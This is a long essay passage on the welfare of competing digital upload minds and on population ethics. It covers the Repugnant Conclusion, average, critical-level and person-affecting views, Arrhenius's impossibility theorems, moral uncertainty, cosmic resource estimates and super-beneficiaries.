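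This may be the closest parallel with life at subsistence. An upload needn't feel hungry, but she could always lose her next contract to a cheaper rival. If unease about this made her work harder, it would have to last as long as the threat did. If it lowered the quality of her work, selection would reduce the unease.

Animals also suffer from bodily failures such as arthritis in old age, which evolution does little to prevent because it comes after most reproduction. According to the essay, nothing similar produces chronic happiness, since a blissful animal would neglect its survival. A clan could repair a copy in chronic pain or restart her from an earlier state, but it would have a financial reason to do so only if the pain slowed her down.

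### Whether efficient work would be fun

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun* (2014), a reprinted passage from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns readers not to judge a working upload's mood by imagining themselves in her place. He starts with how people feel today. Average happiness in worldwide surveys is 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Studies that ask how often people have recently had good and bad feelings average about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. These figures suggest that most people feel fairly good, but they cover life in general, not just working hours.

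Bostrom doesn't put much weight on them, because the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery would make mood easy to change. In a competitive economy, the owners of capital would choose whichever mood produced the most work. The lawyer's happiness would then depend less on her surroundings than on which mood made her most productive.

He finds no compelling reason to think the answer is a happy mood. Moderate happiness may have helped hunter-gatherers but might not help software that does office work. Cheerfulness may also have spread because it told others that someone was healthy and well liked. If so, humans are more cheerful than efficient work requires, and the surplus could disappear once clients have better ways to judge a lawyer. Joyful workers might be more prone to fanciful ideas, which most employers wouldn't want. An anxious determination to avoid mistakes might be the most productive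 attitude in most jobs.

Bostrom claims only that nobody knows any of this to be false. To show how bad it might be, he imagines someone running on a steep treadmill with no break until her death, more than 49 years away. He takes the hopeful case equally seriously. Uploads needn't suffer injury or illness, and if people work best in a state of "joyful eagerness", their era could be close to paradise.

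Experiments on learning give a little evidence about whether discomfort is useful. Reducing Suffering cites early studies in which rats learned to choose between two options faster from punishment alone than from reward alone. Early studies of people found the same with negative feedback. One explanation is that with two options, being told "wrong" reveals the right answer, while being told "right" may reflect a lucky guess. A study with four categories found no difference between the two kinds of feedback. So the advantage may come from the information, which an employer could supply without hurting anyone. A lawyer choosing among hundreds of possible clauses would learn very little from hearing that one was wrong.

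Selection for people who like work is another reason for optimism, which *Superintelligence 18* lists among Bostrom's considerations. Copies of a lawyer who loves contracts should love them too. But lenders would be just as willing to copy a joyless lawyer who was equally keen to work. Groff and Ng note that dopamine appears to regulate motivation while serotonin has a large role in mood, so drive and enjoyment are at least partly separate in the brain. The two probably go together fairly often in ordinary volunteers, but they might not after repeated editing, because an employer who wants more contracts could increase drive without increasing enjoyment.

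### Who would edit mood

Suppose researchers develop an edit that makes a copy feel two units better at all times. If it also raises her output by 1 percent, every clan will have to adopt it, including clans that care nothing about welfare. If it has no effect on output, even a weak preference could decide whether it is adopted, such as the lawyer's wish to feel better or an owner's mild kindness.

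Such an edit could be very cheap for each mind. If it costs 1,000,000 to develop and the clan has a million copies, each copy's share is 1. The original could also have the edit before she is copied, so that all her copies inherit it. She has a better reason than a lender to pay for this, particularly if she thinks of the copies as herself. Shulman, writing about far richer civilisations, thought that quite weak benevolence might be enough to produce more pleasure than pain.

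Happiness is harder to sustain if it slightly reduces output. A loss of 1 percent on a wage of 1,000 is 10 a year. A clan earning 10 percent above its costs can easily afford that, but the loss would take the whole surplus of a clan earning 1 percent above its costs. Over many rounds of copying, clans that refuse the edit would also outgrow those that accept it.

An upload who controls her own moods could make herself ecstatic whatever she does. This is the kind of loophole Christiano describes, and she would probably lose her hardware to someone who still cares about contracts. A commenter on Shulman's post expected Darwinian competition to remove minds of this kind. He expected little extreme suffering to remain either, since it is equally unproductive, but he made an exception for extortion. Someone who cares about uploads might hand over resources to prevent a rival from torturing them,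 and the threat would be easier to carry out if minds were easy to edit. Another commenter asked whether promises of extreme pleasure might be as common as these threats.

Owners have reason to choose whichever mood brings in the most contracts, but as the earlier pair of copies shows, that may not determine whether the lawyer's life is better or worse than nothing. Bostrom suggests letting uploads choose oblivion if their lives become permanently worse than nothing. This would give owners a reason to care about the copies' welfare, because a copy that leaves stops earning. But an owner who can reload the lawyer from a state saved this morning loses only a few hours of work, and may do the same again tomorrow. The option to leave would protect her better if using it also prevented anyone from restarting her saved states.

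Bostrom thinks pleasure and pain might eventually disappear, because they may not be the best way to motivate a complex artificial mind. A later mind might instead store a description of its goals and work out how to achieve them.

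## Whether a vast population of barely good lives is a good outcome

Suppose selection has left the lawyer's copies with lives just above the zero line. Each copy has mild pleasures, a few friends at work and a lot of boredom, and on balance her life is worth living. Theories in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people, conflict on whether an enormous number of such lives would be good.

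One possible future, the crowded future, contains 10^15 digital copies, each with a lifetime welfare of 1. Another, the small future, contains 10^10 people, somewhat more than are alive today, each with a lifetime welfare of 100. On this scale, a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the one living it, and a life at 100 is excellent. The two futures are alike in every other way that matters.

Parfit noticed in 1984 that some plausible principles have a disturbing implication. For any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In one of his examples of a life barely worth living, the only pleasures are Muzak and potatoes.

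### Two steps from the small future to the crowded one

Parfit's own argument starts by adding people with worthwhile lives to a world without affecting anyone already there, which philosophers call mere addition. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, uses a version in which the existing people also gain a little. It needs a third future between the other two:

- Small: 10^10 people at 100.
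- Mixed: the same 10^10 people at 101, plus almost 10^15 copies at 0.5.
- Crowded: the same people and copies as in the mixed future, all at 1.

The mixed future seems better than the small one because the original people gain a unit each and the copies have lives worth living. The crowded future seems better than the mixed one because the same individuals share welfare equally and their average rises from about 0.5 to 1. So the crowded future is better than the small one, provided that "better than" is transitive (if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z).

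Huemer supports the first step by noting that everyone who would exist in either future has a selfish reason to prefer the mixed one. Rejecting the second step requires thinking that equality makes an outcome worse, which hardly anybody believes. Rejecting transitivity also has a drawback. A woman who prefers mixed to small, crowded to mixed, and small to crowded would pay a little for each exchange, and after three payments she would be back where she started with less money.

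Most opponents reject the first step. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) reports Parfit's comment that most people find it easy to believe that adding lives barely worth living makes the world worse.

Another argument for the same conclusion uses many smaller steps. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) repeatedly doubles a population, taking one unit of welfare from each person each time. Starting from the small future, the first doublings nearly double total welfare. Later ones raise it by a smaller proportion, and the 99th, which lowers everyone from 2 to 1, leaves the total unchanged, with about 6 × 10^39 people at a welfare of 1. Anyone who thinks this is worse than the small future, and who accepts transitivity, has to say which doubling was a mistake. A growing copy clan would go through a similar series, with each round of copying lowering pay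 a little further.

### Totals, averages and thresholds

On the total view, one population is better than another if its total welfare is greater. The crowded future has a total of 10^15 and the small future has 10^12, so on this view the crowded one is a thousand times better. The main objection to the total view is that it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

On the average view, the small future is better, because its average is 100 and the crowded future's is 1. But suppose the small future already exists and somebody has to add either the 10^15 copies or ten billion people in torment, at −90. Adding the copies would lower the average to about 1, while adding the tormented people would lower it only to 5. The average view therefore implies that adding the tormented people would be better. This is an instance of what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with lives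 below the zero line can be better than adding people with lives above it.

The average view also makes the value of a new life depend on people who have nothing to do with it. If the ancient Egyptians were very happy, creating another contented person is more likely to lower the average over all of history. Parfit thought it absurd that research in Egyptology could bear on whether to have children.

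The average view might not even favour the small future. If N minds already exist with an average welfare of b, adding m minds at welfare w changes the average by

m × (w − b) / (N + m)

When the number of other minds, N, is far larger than the number in the future being judged, m, only m × (w − b) affects the average view's ranking, where w is the average welfare in that future and b is the average among the other minds. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that the average view then ranks futures like a view that subtracts b from the welfare of each life and sums the results. If the universe already contains 10^20 other minds with an average welfare of 0.5, the crowded future scores 5 × 10^14 and the small one about 10^12, so the average view ranks the crowded future higher.

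Variable-value views are a compromise. They behave like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. Ng described a version that multiplies average welfare by

f(n) = 1 + k + k^2 + … + k^(n−1), with k between 0 and 1

f(n) never exceeds 1/(1 − k), however large the population n becomes, and the theory does not specify what this ceiling should be. If it is 10^11, the crowded future is worth about 10^11 and the small one about 9.5 × 10^11, so the small future is better. If it is 10^13, the crowded future is ten times as valuable as the small one.

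Ng himself preferred the total view. His formula also implies the Sadistic Conclusion. In Arrhenius's example, k is 0.9 and one person exists with a welfare of 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at −1 gives about 94. *Revisiting variable value population principles* extends the problem to a much larger class of views. Given a fairly mild technical condition, any view in this class that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic one.

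The philosopher Theodore Sider found a formula that counts the best life in full and discounts each worse one more heavily, so adding a good life never lowers a population's value. But it favours inequality, and Sider rejected it for this reason. If k is again 0.9, two people at 10 are worth 10 + 9 = 19. One person at 11 and another at 8.95 are worth slightly more, about 19.06, although their total welfare is lower.

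On a critical-level view with a threshold of 2 for each life, the crowded future is worth

10^15 × (1 − 2) = −10^15

and the small one is worth 10^10 × (100 − 2) = 9.8 × 10^11. The crowded future is then much worse than an empty universe. This verdict depends heavily on the threshold, because at anything below about 0.999 the crowded future is better than the small one.

The objection to critical levels is even more serious than the one to averages. With a threshold of 2, a population of ten trillion people in agony at −50 has a value of −5.2 × 10^14, which is only about half as bad as the crowded future of copies with mildly pleasant lives. Arrhenius calls this the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. Under a critical level, an improvement can also count as a loss. Ten billion copies at 1 have a total value of −10^10, but a quadrillion copies at 1.5 have a total value of −5 × 10^14, although there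 are more of them and each has a better life.

It is hard to see how a supporter could treat lives between zero and the threshold as neither improving nor worsening the world. A life at 1 is worse than a life at 2, so if adding the life at 2 makes no difference, adding the life at 1 presumably makes the world worse.

On critical-range views, one future is at least as good as another only if it does at least as well at every threshold in some range. With a range from 0 to 2, the crowded future does better at 0 and the small one does better at 2, so neither is better, and they aren't equally good. This is less extreme than calling the crowded future a disaster. But the crowded future is also not better than the one with ten trillion people in agony, which does better at a threshold of 2.

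### Whether only some people's welfare counts

Some philosophers hold person-affecting views, on which one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. On these views, it matters who exists in each outcome. The philosopher Jan Narveson's argument, as Huemer presents it, applies if the ten billion people of the small future also exist in the crowded one. The small future is better for them because their welfare is 100 there and only 1 in the crowded future. It can't be worse for the other copies, because they would never exist in the small future.

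If the two futures have no one in common, neither is better for anybody. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) points out that a person-affecting view may then give no reason to prefer the smaller population. This is hard to accept when its members' lives are a hundred times better. Parfit raised a similar problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *Repugnant Conclusion*. Most people think a woman should postpone pregnancy if this means having a child with a better life, even though it would be a different child.

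Huemer objects that Narveson's view also permits horrors. Suppose a change would slightly benefit everyone alive and create ten billion people in constant agony. The agony would not be worse for the new people than some other life they could have had, so on this view the change is an improvement.

The usual response is that creating a miserable person makes the world worse, but creating a happy one doesn't make it better. This asymmetry fits how people think about having children, since hardly anyone believes that couples must have as many happy children as they can. On this view, the crowded future is neutral if every copy really has a welfare of 1. But if one copy in a thousand is at −1, the good lives don't offset the 10^12 bad ones, so it would be better if none of the copies existed.

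By the same reasoning, the small future would also be bad if even one of its ten billion people had a bad life, because the excellent lives of all the others could not compensate. The philosopher Christoph Fehige, whom Arrhenius cites, goes further and holds that it is intrinsically wrong to create anyone who will have even one unfulfilled preference. On that view, it would be wrong to create any copy whose operator deletes her halfway through a contract she wanted to finish.

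In a milder version, good lives can offset bad ones but can never make a future better than an empty one. The small future is then no longer bad, but it is no better than the crowded future, because both are neutral. To prefer the small future, a supporter needs to add that anyone who creates people should create those who would have the best lives. That rule still doesn't settle how to compare populations of different sizes.

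### Suffering and the best things in life

Two lives with a net welfare of 1 can be very different. One copy may have a single unit of mild pleasure and no suffering. Another may have 1,000 units of pleasure and 999 of suffering. If suffering counts double, the first life is still worth 1, but the second is worth 1,000 − 1,998 = −998. Anyone who gives priority to suffering therefore needs to know how much pleasure and suffering the copies' lives contain, not just the net totals.

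Suffering may also be concentrated in a few lives. If we add 10^12 copies at −100 to the crowded future, perhaps because some owners use pain to punish mistakes, the total falls only from 10^15 to 9 × 10^14. On the total view, this future is still 900 times better than the small one. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, calls such a result the Very Repugnant Conclusion. He notes that somebody could accept Parfit's conclusion but reject this one because they think suffering has greater moral weight.

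If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the trillion tormented copies exactly cancel the quadrillion contented ones. But any finite weight only changes how many contented copies are needed to make the total positive. At a weight of ten, 2 × 10^15 would be enough.

Giving suffering infinite weight, so that no amount of happiness can make up for it, would prevent this. But it would also imply that it is better for ten billion people to lose almost all their welfare than for one person to have a slightly bad life. If ten billion people had a welfare of 100 and one person had −1, it would be better for all of them to have a welfare of 1. Someone could give infinite weight only to extreme suffering, but they would then have to explain why slightly milder suffering is so much less important.

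Perfectionist views have a similar structure but concern the best things in life. Parfit suggested that a change makes things worse if it destroys one of these things, however much it benefits people in other ways. If the small future has great music, deep friendship and serious philosophy, and the crowded future has only Muzak and potatoes, then on this view the crowded future is worse no matter how many copies live in it.

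Parfit's example was a world that keeps Haydn's music but loses Mozart's. He accepted that Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, and that other composers are only slightly inferior to Haydn. Huemer asks how such a small difference could outweigh any amount of other music. He adds that on this view, letting a few people hear Mozart could matter more than feeding and housing millions.

Perfectionism is also a less reliable objection to an upload economy than it first appears. A recording of Mozart costs almost nothing to copy, though a working upload may have no time to listen to it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds could surpass humans in knowledge, moral virtue and depth of friendship. If even a tiny fraction of the 10^15 copies did, the large population might contain better things than the small one, and a perfectionist might have to prefer it even if everyone else was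 bored.

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin conclude that "better than" is not transitive. They accept that a long pleasure can be better than a slightly more intense but shorter one, and also that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as years of ecstasy. Rejecting transitivity lets them hold both views without naming a point at which quality suddenly matters more than quantity. Huemer replies that the intuition about ecstasy weakens if the ecstasy lasts only a second and the mild pleasure lasts a thousand years.

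### What the impossibility theorems show

One might hope that a cleverer formula would solve all this. Arrhenius proved in 2000 that no ranking of populations by welfare can meet a short list of modest requirements. A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose that ten lives at 100 are at least as good as any number of lives at 4, because otherwise something close to the Repugnant Conclusion would be true. Suppose also that it is worth lowering one person from 4 to −1 in order to raise ten others from 4 to 100. Now consider five worlds:

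1. 2,020 people at 2.
2. 20 people at 100 and 2,000 people at 1.
3. 20 people at 100 and one person at −1.
4. 10 people at 100 and 11 people at 4.
5. 10 people at 100 and 2,010 people at 3.

World 1 is at least as good as world 2, since it has as many people, complete equality and a slightly higher average. World 2 is at least as good as world 3, because adding 2,000 good lives can't be worse than adding one bad life. World 3 is at least as good as world 4, because ten people gain 96 units each and one loses 5.

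World 4 is at least as good as world 5, whether or not adding eleven people at welfare level 4 to the ten excellent lives makes the outcome worse. If it doesn't, world 4 is at least as good as the ten excellent lives alone. Those are at least as good as 2,020 lives at level 4, which are at least as good as world 5 because world 5 has inequality and a lower average. If it does, adding far more people at the lower level of 3, as in world 5, must be at least as bad.

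It follows that world 1 is at least as good as world 5. But the two worlds have the same number of people, and everyone in world 5 is better off than anyone in world 1, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. Changing the numbers doesn't avoid the contradiction, because the proof works for whatever numbers one thinks are large enough.

Supporters of each view must give up a different claim. Supporters of the total view must deny that ten excellent lives are at least as good as any number of lives at welfare level 4. On the average view and critical-level views, world 3 is better than world 2. If no amount of happiness can compensate for suffering, world 4 is better than world 3.

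Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't remove every problem. In his 2011 theorem, Arrhenius replaces the requirement that a theory avoid it with a weaker one, which still rules out the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Roughly, adding some number of excellent lives must be at least as good as adding some number of horrible lives along with any number of barely good ones. He shows that even this requirement conflicts with four other conditions, which concern equality, trade-offs between people and the difference between good and bad lives. Unlike his earlier theorem, this one doesn't require every pair of populations to be comparable, so a critical-range view can't escape it just by leaving some pairs unranked.

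The theorems don't determine which assumption to reject. *Population axiology* (Greaves 2017) concludes that choosing a theory seems to mean choosing which intuition one is least unwilling to give up. According to *The Repugnant Conclusion* (Arrhenius and Andersson 2022), adding rights or justice to welfare doesn't avoid the problem, because the problem affects any moral theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal. But Knutsson, who has written on the history of the field, thinks satisfactory answers already exist.

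### The case for accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Huemer argues that we should abandon the intuition against the conclusion. People comparing the two futures may imagine living in each and prefer the one where they would be happier, which ignores how many others get to live. People also can't picture very large numbers, so 10^15 lives feel much like 10^10. And they underestimate how small amounts add up. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick, though most people would guess less than a hundred feet.

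He also suggests that people think of a life barely worth living as a bad life. He mentions the more controversial idea that even comfortable people today have lives only just worth living. If that is true, life in the crowded future might resemble life in a rich country today, and that future would be harder to call repugnant.

These explanations weaken the intuition, but they don't show that it is mistaken. Someone can calculate correctly that the crowded future has a thousand times as much welfare and still doubt that more welfare always makes a better future. Barely good lives are also hard to recognise, which affects the case for creating them. If a planner puts each copy's welfare at 1 and it is really −1, the total is −10^15. An error of two units, on a scale where an excellent life scores 100, would be easy to make because the zero line is so uncertain.

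Huemer also finds an inconsistency in how people value new lives. Jon and Mary are thinking about having a third child, who would be happy but would make their own lives slightly worse. A friend says it would be better not to, which seems reasonable. Twenty years later, at dinner with that third child, Sally, he says it would have been better if she had never been born. Most people find this offensive, although he is making the same judgement about the same facts. An investor who decides not to fund a contented copy is in the same position as the friend before Sally existed, with nobody to face afterwards. But the friend's later remark may seem wrong mainly because it is cruel to Sally, in which case the example is weaker evidence about the value of creating her.

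In 2021, Zuber and 28 other philosophers and economists tried to make the dispute less important by agreeing that a theory isn't inadequate just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Only some of them accept the conclusion itself, while others think "a life worth living" is too unclear for the conclusion to be a useful test. They note that Parfit later called some of his own earlier reasoning a mistake, because a conclusion's implausibility doesn't justify rejecting a strong argument for it. This is a good reason not to dismiss the total view at once, but people can still count the conclusion against it.

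### Choosing a future without knowing which view is right

Someone who can't decide between these views may still have to decide whether to permit mass copying. One approach is to multiply the value of each option on each view by the probability that the view is correct, then add the results for each option. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that as the number of lives grows, this method increasingly favours whatever the total and critical-level views favour, even if those views are unlikely to be true.

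Comparing the two futures shows why. The total and average views use different scales, so this calculation assumes that one extra unit of average welfare in a world of ten billion people is worth 10^10 on both. The small future is then better by 9.9 × 10^11 on the average view, and the crowded one is better by 9.99 × 10^14 on the total view. The crowded future has the higher expected value if the total view has more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being right and the average view has the remaining probability.

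If the alternative is instead a critical level of 2, both theories assign the crowded future a value of about 10^15, but with opposite signs, so it has the higher expected value only if the total view is at least slightly more likely than not. *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term* (Rozendal 2019) adds that views which treat good and bad lives asymmetrically can also give unlimited weight to large numbers. If some of the copies would be miserable, such a view could count as strongly against the crowded future as the total view counts for it.

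The method has two well-known difficulties. The common scale above was assumed for convenience, and a different scale would change the 0.1 percent. Also, a theory that someone thinks almost certainly false can determine the result if it assigns large enough values. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord devote chapters to both problems in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). A person who finds the second result absurd could act on the theory she thinks most likely, but she would then disregard an outcome that is disastrous on every other view.

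### Whether copying changes Parfit's question

Parfit's thought experiment only requires that we can imagine a vast population of barely good lives. Zuber and colleagues note that a population that large may never be possible, so a theory that implies the Repugnant Conclusion may never have repugnant implications in practice. Free copying makes this less reassuring because it would remove one of the main obstacles to creating an enormous population, though limits on matter and energy might still prevent it.

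Parfit's people are also different individuals, whereas the crowded future might consist of a few thousand clans of copies. It could therefore be worth less if Kent's intuition is right that near repeats are worth less than different lives. But the total view would rank it below the small future only if each copy counted for less than a thousandth of a separate person. If each copy counts for a hundredth, the crowded future is still worth 10^13, ten times as much as the small one. On critical-level views, it also matters whether each copy counts as a new life.

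The copies might also say that they are glad to exist, which Parfit's imaginary people never do. Huemer defends the first step from the small future to the crowded one by asking what each person would rationally prefer for her own sake, so the copies' gladness seems to support that step. However, selection favours minds that want to exist whether or not their lives are good, so what the copies want may differ from what would be rational for them to want. Their consent matters more to whether anybody has wronged them than to whether the outcome is good. It also gives them a reason to object if someone stops them from having copies of their own, a complaint that unborn people cannot make.

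The most important difference may be that Hanson's scenario resembles the mixed future more than the crowded one. Humans who own capital become richer, while almost everyone else is a copy with very little. Anyone who ranks this below the small future has to object to adding people with worthwhile lives even when everyone who already exists gains. The average view and critical-level views imply that ranking. A person-affecting view that counts only the welfare of those who already exist favours the copying.

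The second step, in which everyone shares welfare equally, would be harder to carry out in practice. Suppose the owners gave up their wealth to raise each copy's welfare from 0.5 to 1. If copying remained unrestricted, the money could instead fund new copies at 0.5. Shulman and Bostrom warn that Malthusian growth would make claims for such transfers effectively impossible to satisfy. The extra copies might make the outcome better on the total view, but the owners would have become poor without making any existing copy better off.

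## Cosmic scale and the other uses of the same resources

One star could probably run a hundred million times as many digital minds as a future of 10^15 copies would contain. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, assumes that a digital mind needs about 20 watts, as a human brain does, and that 1 percent of the Sun's output powers such minds. That is enough for about 10^23 of them at once. The same assumptions give 10^34 for the Milky Way and 10^44 for the part of the universe that people could ever affect. Newberry describes the report as a working draft that probably contains errors.

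### How many lives the reachable stars could support

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite Bostrom's 2003 estimate of 10^25 minds per star. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* shows how to reach such a figure. Solar panels around a star might power about 10^42 computer operations a second. A brain with 10^11 neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 operations per synapse per second needs 10^16 operations a second. The star could run 10^26 such minds, and Arbital gives 10^25 as a minimum. The estimate is very rough, since 100 operations a second may be too few to reproduce a synapse faithfully.

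In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that the LessWrong post *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* reprints, Bostrom considered every star that probes could reach before the expansion of the universe carries the rest away. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, put the number of reachable stars at 10^18 to 10^20. For biological humans, Bostrom supposed that a tenth of the stars have a habitable planet, and that each planet supports a billion people for a billion years. If a life lasts a century, 10^7 lifetimes fit into that period, so the higher number of stars gives

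10^20 × 0.1 × 10^9 × 10^7 = 10^35 lives

Uploads could be far more numerous. Bostrom imagined computers that capture all of a star's light and work close to the physical limit of efficiency. According to *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group as *Superintelligence 18*, these computers could perform at least 10^85 operations in total, enough to emulate 10^58 human lives. Each life of 100 subjective years would therefore take about 10^27 operations, or 3 × 10^17 per second at human speed.

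The physical limit comes from Landauer's principle, which gives the least energy needed to erase one bit of information at temperature T:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. If every operation erases one bit, an upload needs just under a thousandth of a watt, and a star like the Sun could run about 4 × 10^29 uploads. That is a few million times Newberry's figure, because Newberry assumes much less efficient computers and uses only 1 percent of the light. Hanson's seven-millimetre upload would need about 0.06 watts at human speed, which falls between the two estimates.

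Since the energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, a joule might allow more computation in a colder universe. Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that a civilisation might therefore stay dormant until the universe had cooled. A commenter on the LessWrong post puts the gain from waiting at a factor of 10^30. But *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) disputes the thermodynamics. It accepts that even a computer designed to avoid erasing information must erase some to correct its errors, but argues that the incentive to wait exists only in a toy model that does not approximate our universe. This objection doesn't affect Bostrom's figure of 10^58, which doesn't depend on waiting.

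The estimate depends on there being no other civilisations in the observable universe, and one commenter would divide it by 1,000 to allow for them. It is also an estimate of how many lives could exist, which Newberry points out is different from how many we should expect. Another commenter doubts that counting lives makes sense if future societies resemble swarms, in which no individual has a clear identity or can suffer.

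Bostrom supposed that the emulations would live "rich and happy lives" in virtual surroundings. For uploads at subsistence, this is the most important assumption, and it doesn't follow from the physical limits on how many uploads there could be.

### How a small minority can decide the total

Suppose that 99.5 percent of lives have a welfare of 1 and the other 0.5 percent have a welfare of −300. The average is

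0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × (−300) = −0.505

With 10^58 lives, total welfare is about −5 × 10^57, even though 199 in every 200 people have lives worth living. A welfare of −300 is extreme on a scale where an excellent human life is worth 100. But Sotala and Gloor point out that future technologies might produce states of mind worse than any that human biology allows.

The total turns negative once more than one life in 301 is miserable. A planner who expects 0.3 percent of lives to be miserable would predict an average of 0.097 and approve the project. If the true figure is 0.5 percent, her error of two lives in a thousand makes the result vastly bad instead of vastly good. She might miss the mistake even if she interviewed people, since a random sample of 200 would have about a 37 percent chance of including nobody from the miserable group.

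Copying makes such mistakes more likely to affect many people at once. Among biological humans, misery has many separate causes. But if the population consists of 200 equally large clans, a single fault in one clan's original scan could make 0.5 percent of everyone miserable.

Sotala and Gloor distinguish several kinds of bad outcome. In a "net suffering outcome", more people have lives filled mostly with suffering than with happiness. In an "astronomical suffering outcome", even a small fraction of the population suffers far more than everyone in Earth's history put together. The example above is an astronomical suffering outcome but not a net suffering outcome, because happy people greatly outnumber unhappy ones. Comparing the numbers of happy and unhappy people wouldn't show how bad the example is on the total view, because it treats a life at −300 like a life at −1.

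### Dividing a fixed budget

Even if nobody is miserable, the same resources could support fewer minds that each live better. Suppose a budget R is divided equally so that each mind gets a share r. There are then R/r minds. Let z be the share that puts a mind exactly on the zero line, and suppose that welfare is ln(r/z). Each doubling of the share then adds the same amount of welfare, so extra resources help a poor mind more than a rich one. The total is

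W = (R/r) × ln(r/z)

Our lawyer's copies each need 1,000 a year. If the budget is a billion a year and z is 909, the possibilities include:

| Share per mind | Number of minds | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9z | 1,222,000 | −0.105 | −129,000 |
| 1.1z | 1,000,000 | 0.095 | 95,000 |
| 2.72z | 405,000 | 1.00 | 405,000 |
| 10z | 110,000 | 2.30 | 253,000 |
| 43z | 25,600 | 3.76 | 96,000 |

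Total welfare is highest when each mind gets e times z, or about 2.72z. At that share, giving a little more money to existing minds does as much good as paying for new ones. A million lawyers at 1.1z produce less than a quarter of the maximum, and fewer than 26,000 much richer minds could match the lawyers' total with the same resources. Below z the total is negative, and it falls further as shares shrink because there are more minds and each has a worse life.

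Competition pushes the share down to subsistence regardless of where the zero line is, so it would produce the highest possible total only by luck. That would happen if z were 368, because a subsistence income of 1,000 would then equal 2.72z. If z were 1,111, the same million lawyers would all have lives slightly worse than nothing.

So someone who accepts the total view, and therefore the Repugnant Conclusion, can still object to this future. In this model, dividing the same resources among more people makes the world worse once each share is below 2.72z, and the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't imply that such a division would make it better.

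The figure of 2.72 depends on welfare being logarithmic. If welfare were √(r/z) − 1, the best share would be 4z. A critical-level view with a threshold of c would raise the logarithmic model's best share to e^(1+c) × z. If welfare rose in a straight line above z, it would be best to give everything to one mind, because each additional mind needs another z just to reach zero welfare. But on any curve where a share above z makes life worth living, the best share is above z.

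A defender of competition could reply that the budget isn't fixed. Competing firms may build computers and reach new stars faster than a coordinated civilisation would, and the expansion of the universe puts more galaxies out of reach while people wait. In the example, competition would have to make the budget about 4.2 times as large to match the best division. A few years of faster growth could well do that in a young economy. It is less likely over cosmic time, because the speed of light limits how much anyone can reach and a coordinated civilisation could also send out probes early.

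### Super-beneficiaries

Changing the minds could matter even more than changing their shares. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", which gain far more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. He thought they were an embarrassment for utilitarianism, which seems to require everyone else to give them everything. Shulman and Bostrom consider the term pejorative and prefer "super-beneficiary". They list nine ways in which digital minds might get more welfare than humans from the same resources:

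- they can reproduce quickly and cheaply
- they cost less to keep alive
- they can think faster
- they could spend more of their time in pleasure and less in pain
- their pleasures could be more intense
- their preferences could be easier to satisfy
- their preferences could be stronger
- they could have more of the goods on an objective list, such as knowledge and friendship
- they could be whatever size produces welfare most efficiently

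Ordinary uploads would have the first three advantages. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, as in one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, it would support 120 times as much life. The lawyer's copies might therefore be super-beneficiaries compared with humans, even at subsistence. But they would also inherit human limits on pleasure, such as boredom, though designers could relax those limits.

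Suppose they make a mind that reaches the zero line on a hundredth of what the lawyer needs, and that welfare otherwise follows the same formula. A billion a year could then support about 40 million of these minds at a welfare of 1, and their total welfare would be a hundred times the most that lawyers could produce. Lawyers at 1.1z produce only about a quarter of 1 percent of the new minds' total. On the total view, raising the lawyers' wages would be a small improvement compared with replacing them.

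Anyone who finds this result absurd may doubt that the new minds have so much welfare. Shulman and Bostrom give an extreme example, based on the preference-satisfaction theory, in which designers make a mind that wants only for there to be at least fourteen stars, or for somebody to press a certain red button once. It is hard to believe that pressing the button would make such a life go wonderfully. A preference theorist could exclude preferences that seem unreasonable, as some philosophers exclude an obsession with counting blades of grass. But designers could also create minds that want love, knowledge and achievement and can easily get them in virtual reality. Different theories of welfare allow different routes to super-beneficiaries, so rejecting one route wouldn't rule out such minds.

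Whether to create them is a separate question. According to Shulman and Bostrom, many views on which new good lives are valuable imply that failing to create them would be an existential catastrophe, because most of the future's potential value would be lost. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that humans have moral reason to oppose creating beings with much greater status, power or potential for well-being. Once such beings existed, they might have the strongest claim to almost everything humans own. This reason is specific to humans and would carry little weight with an upload that already had almost nothing.

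### How large a mind should be

The ninth route concerns the size of minds. Suppose that a mind using m times as many resources as the lawyer has m^a times her welfare. Her resources would support 1/m such minds, with m^(a−1) times her welfare in total. If a is 0.9, minds that each use a thousandth of her resources would together have about twice her welfare, and the best future has vast numbers of tiny minds. If a is 1.1, a mind using a thousand times her resources produces about twice as much welfare per unit of resources as she does, and the best future has a few giant minds.

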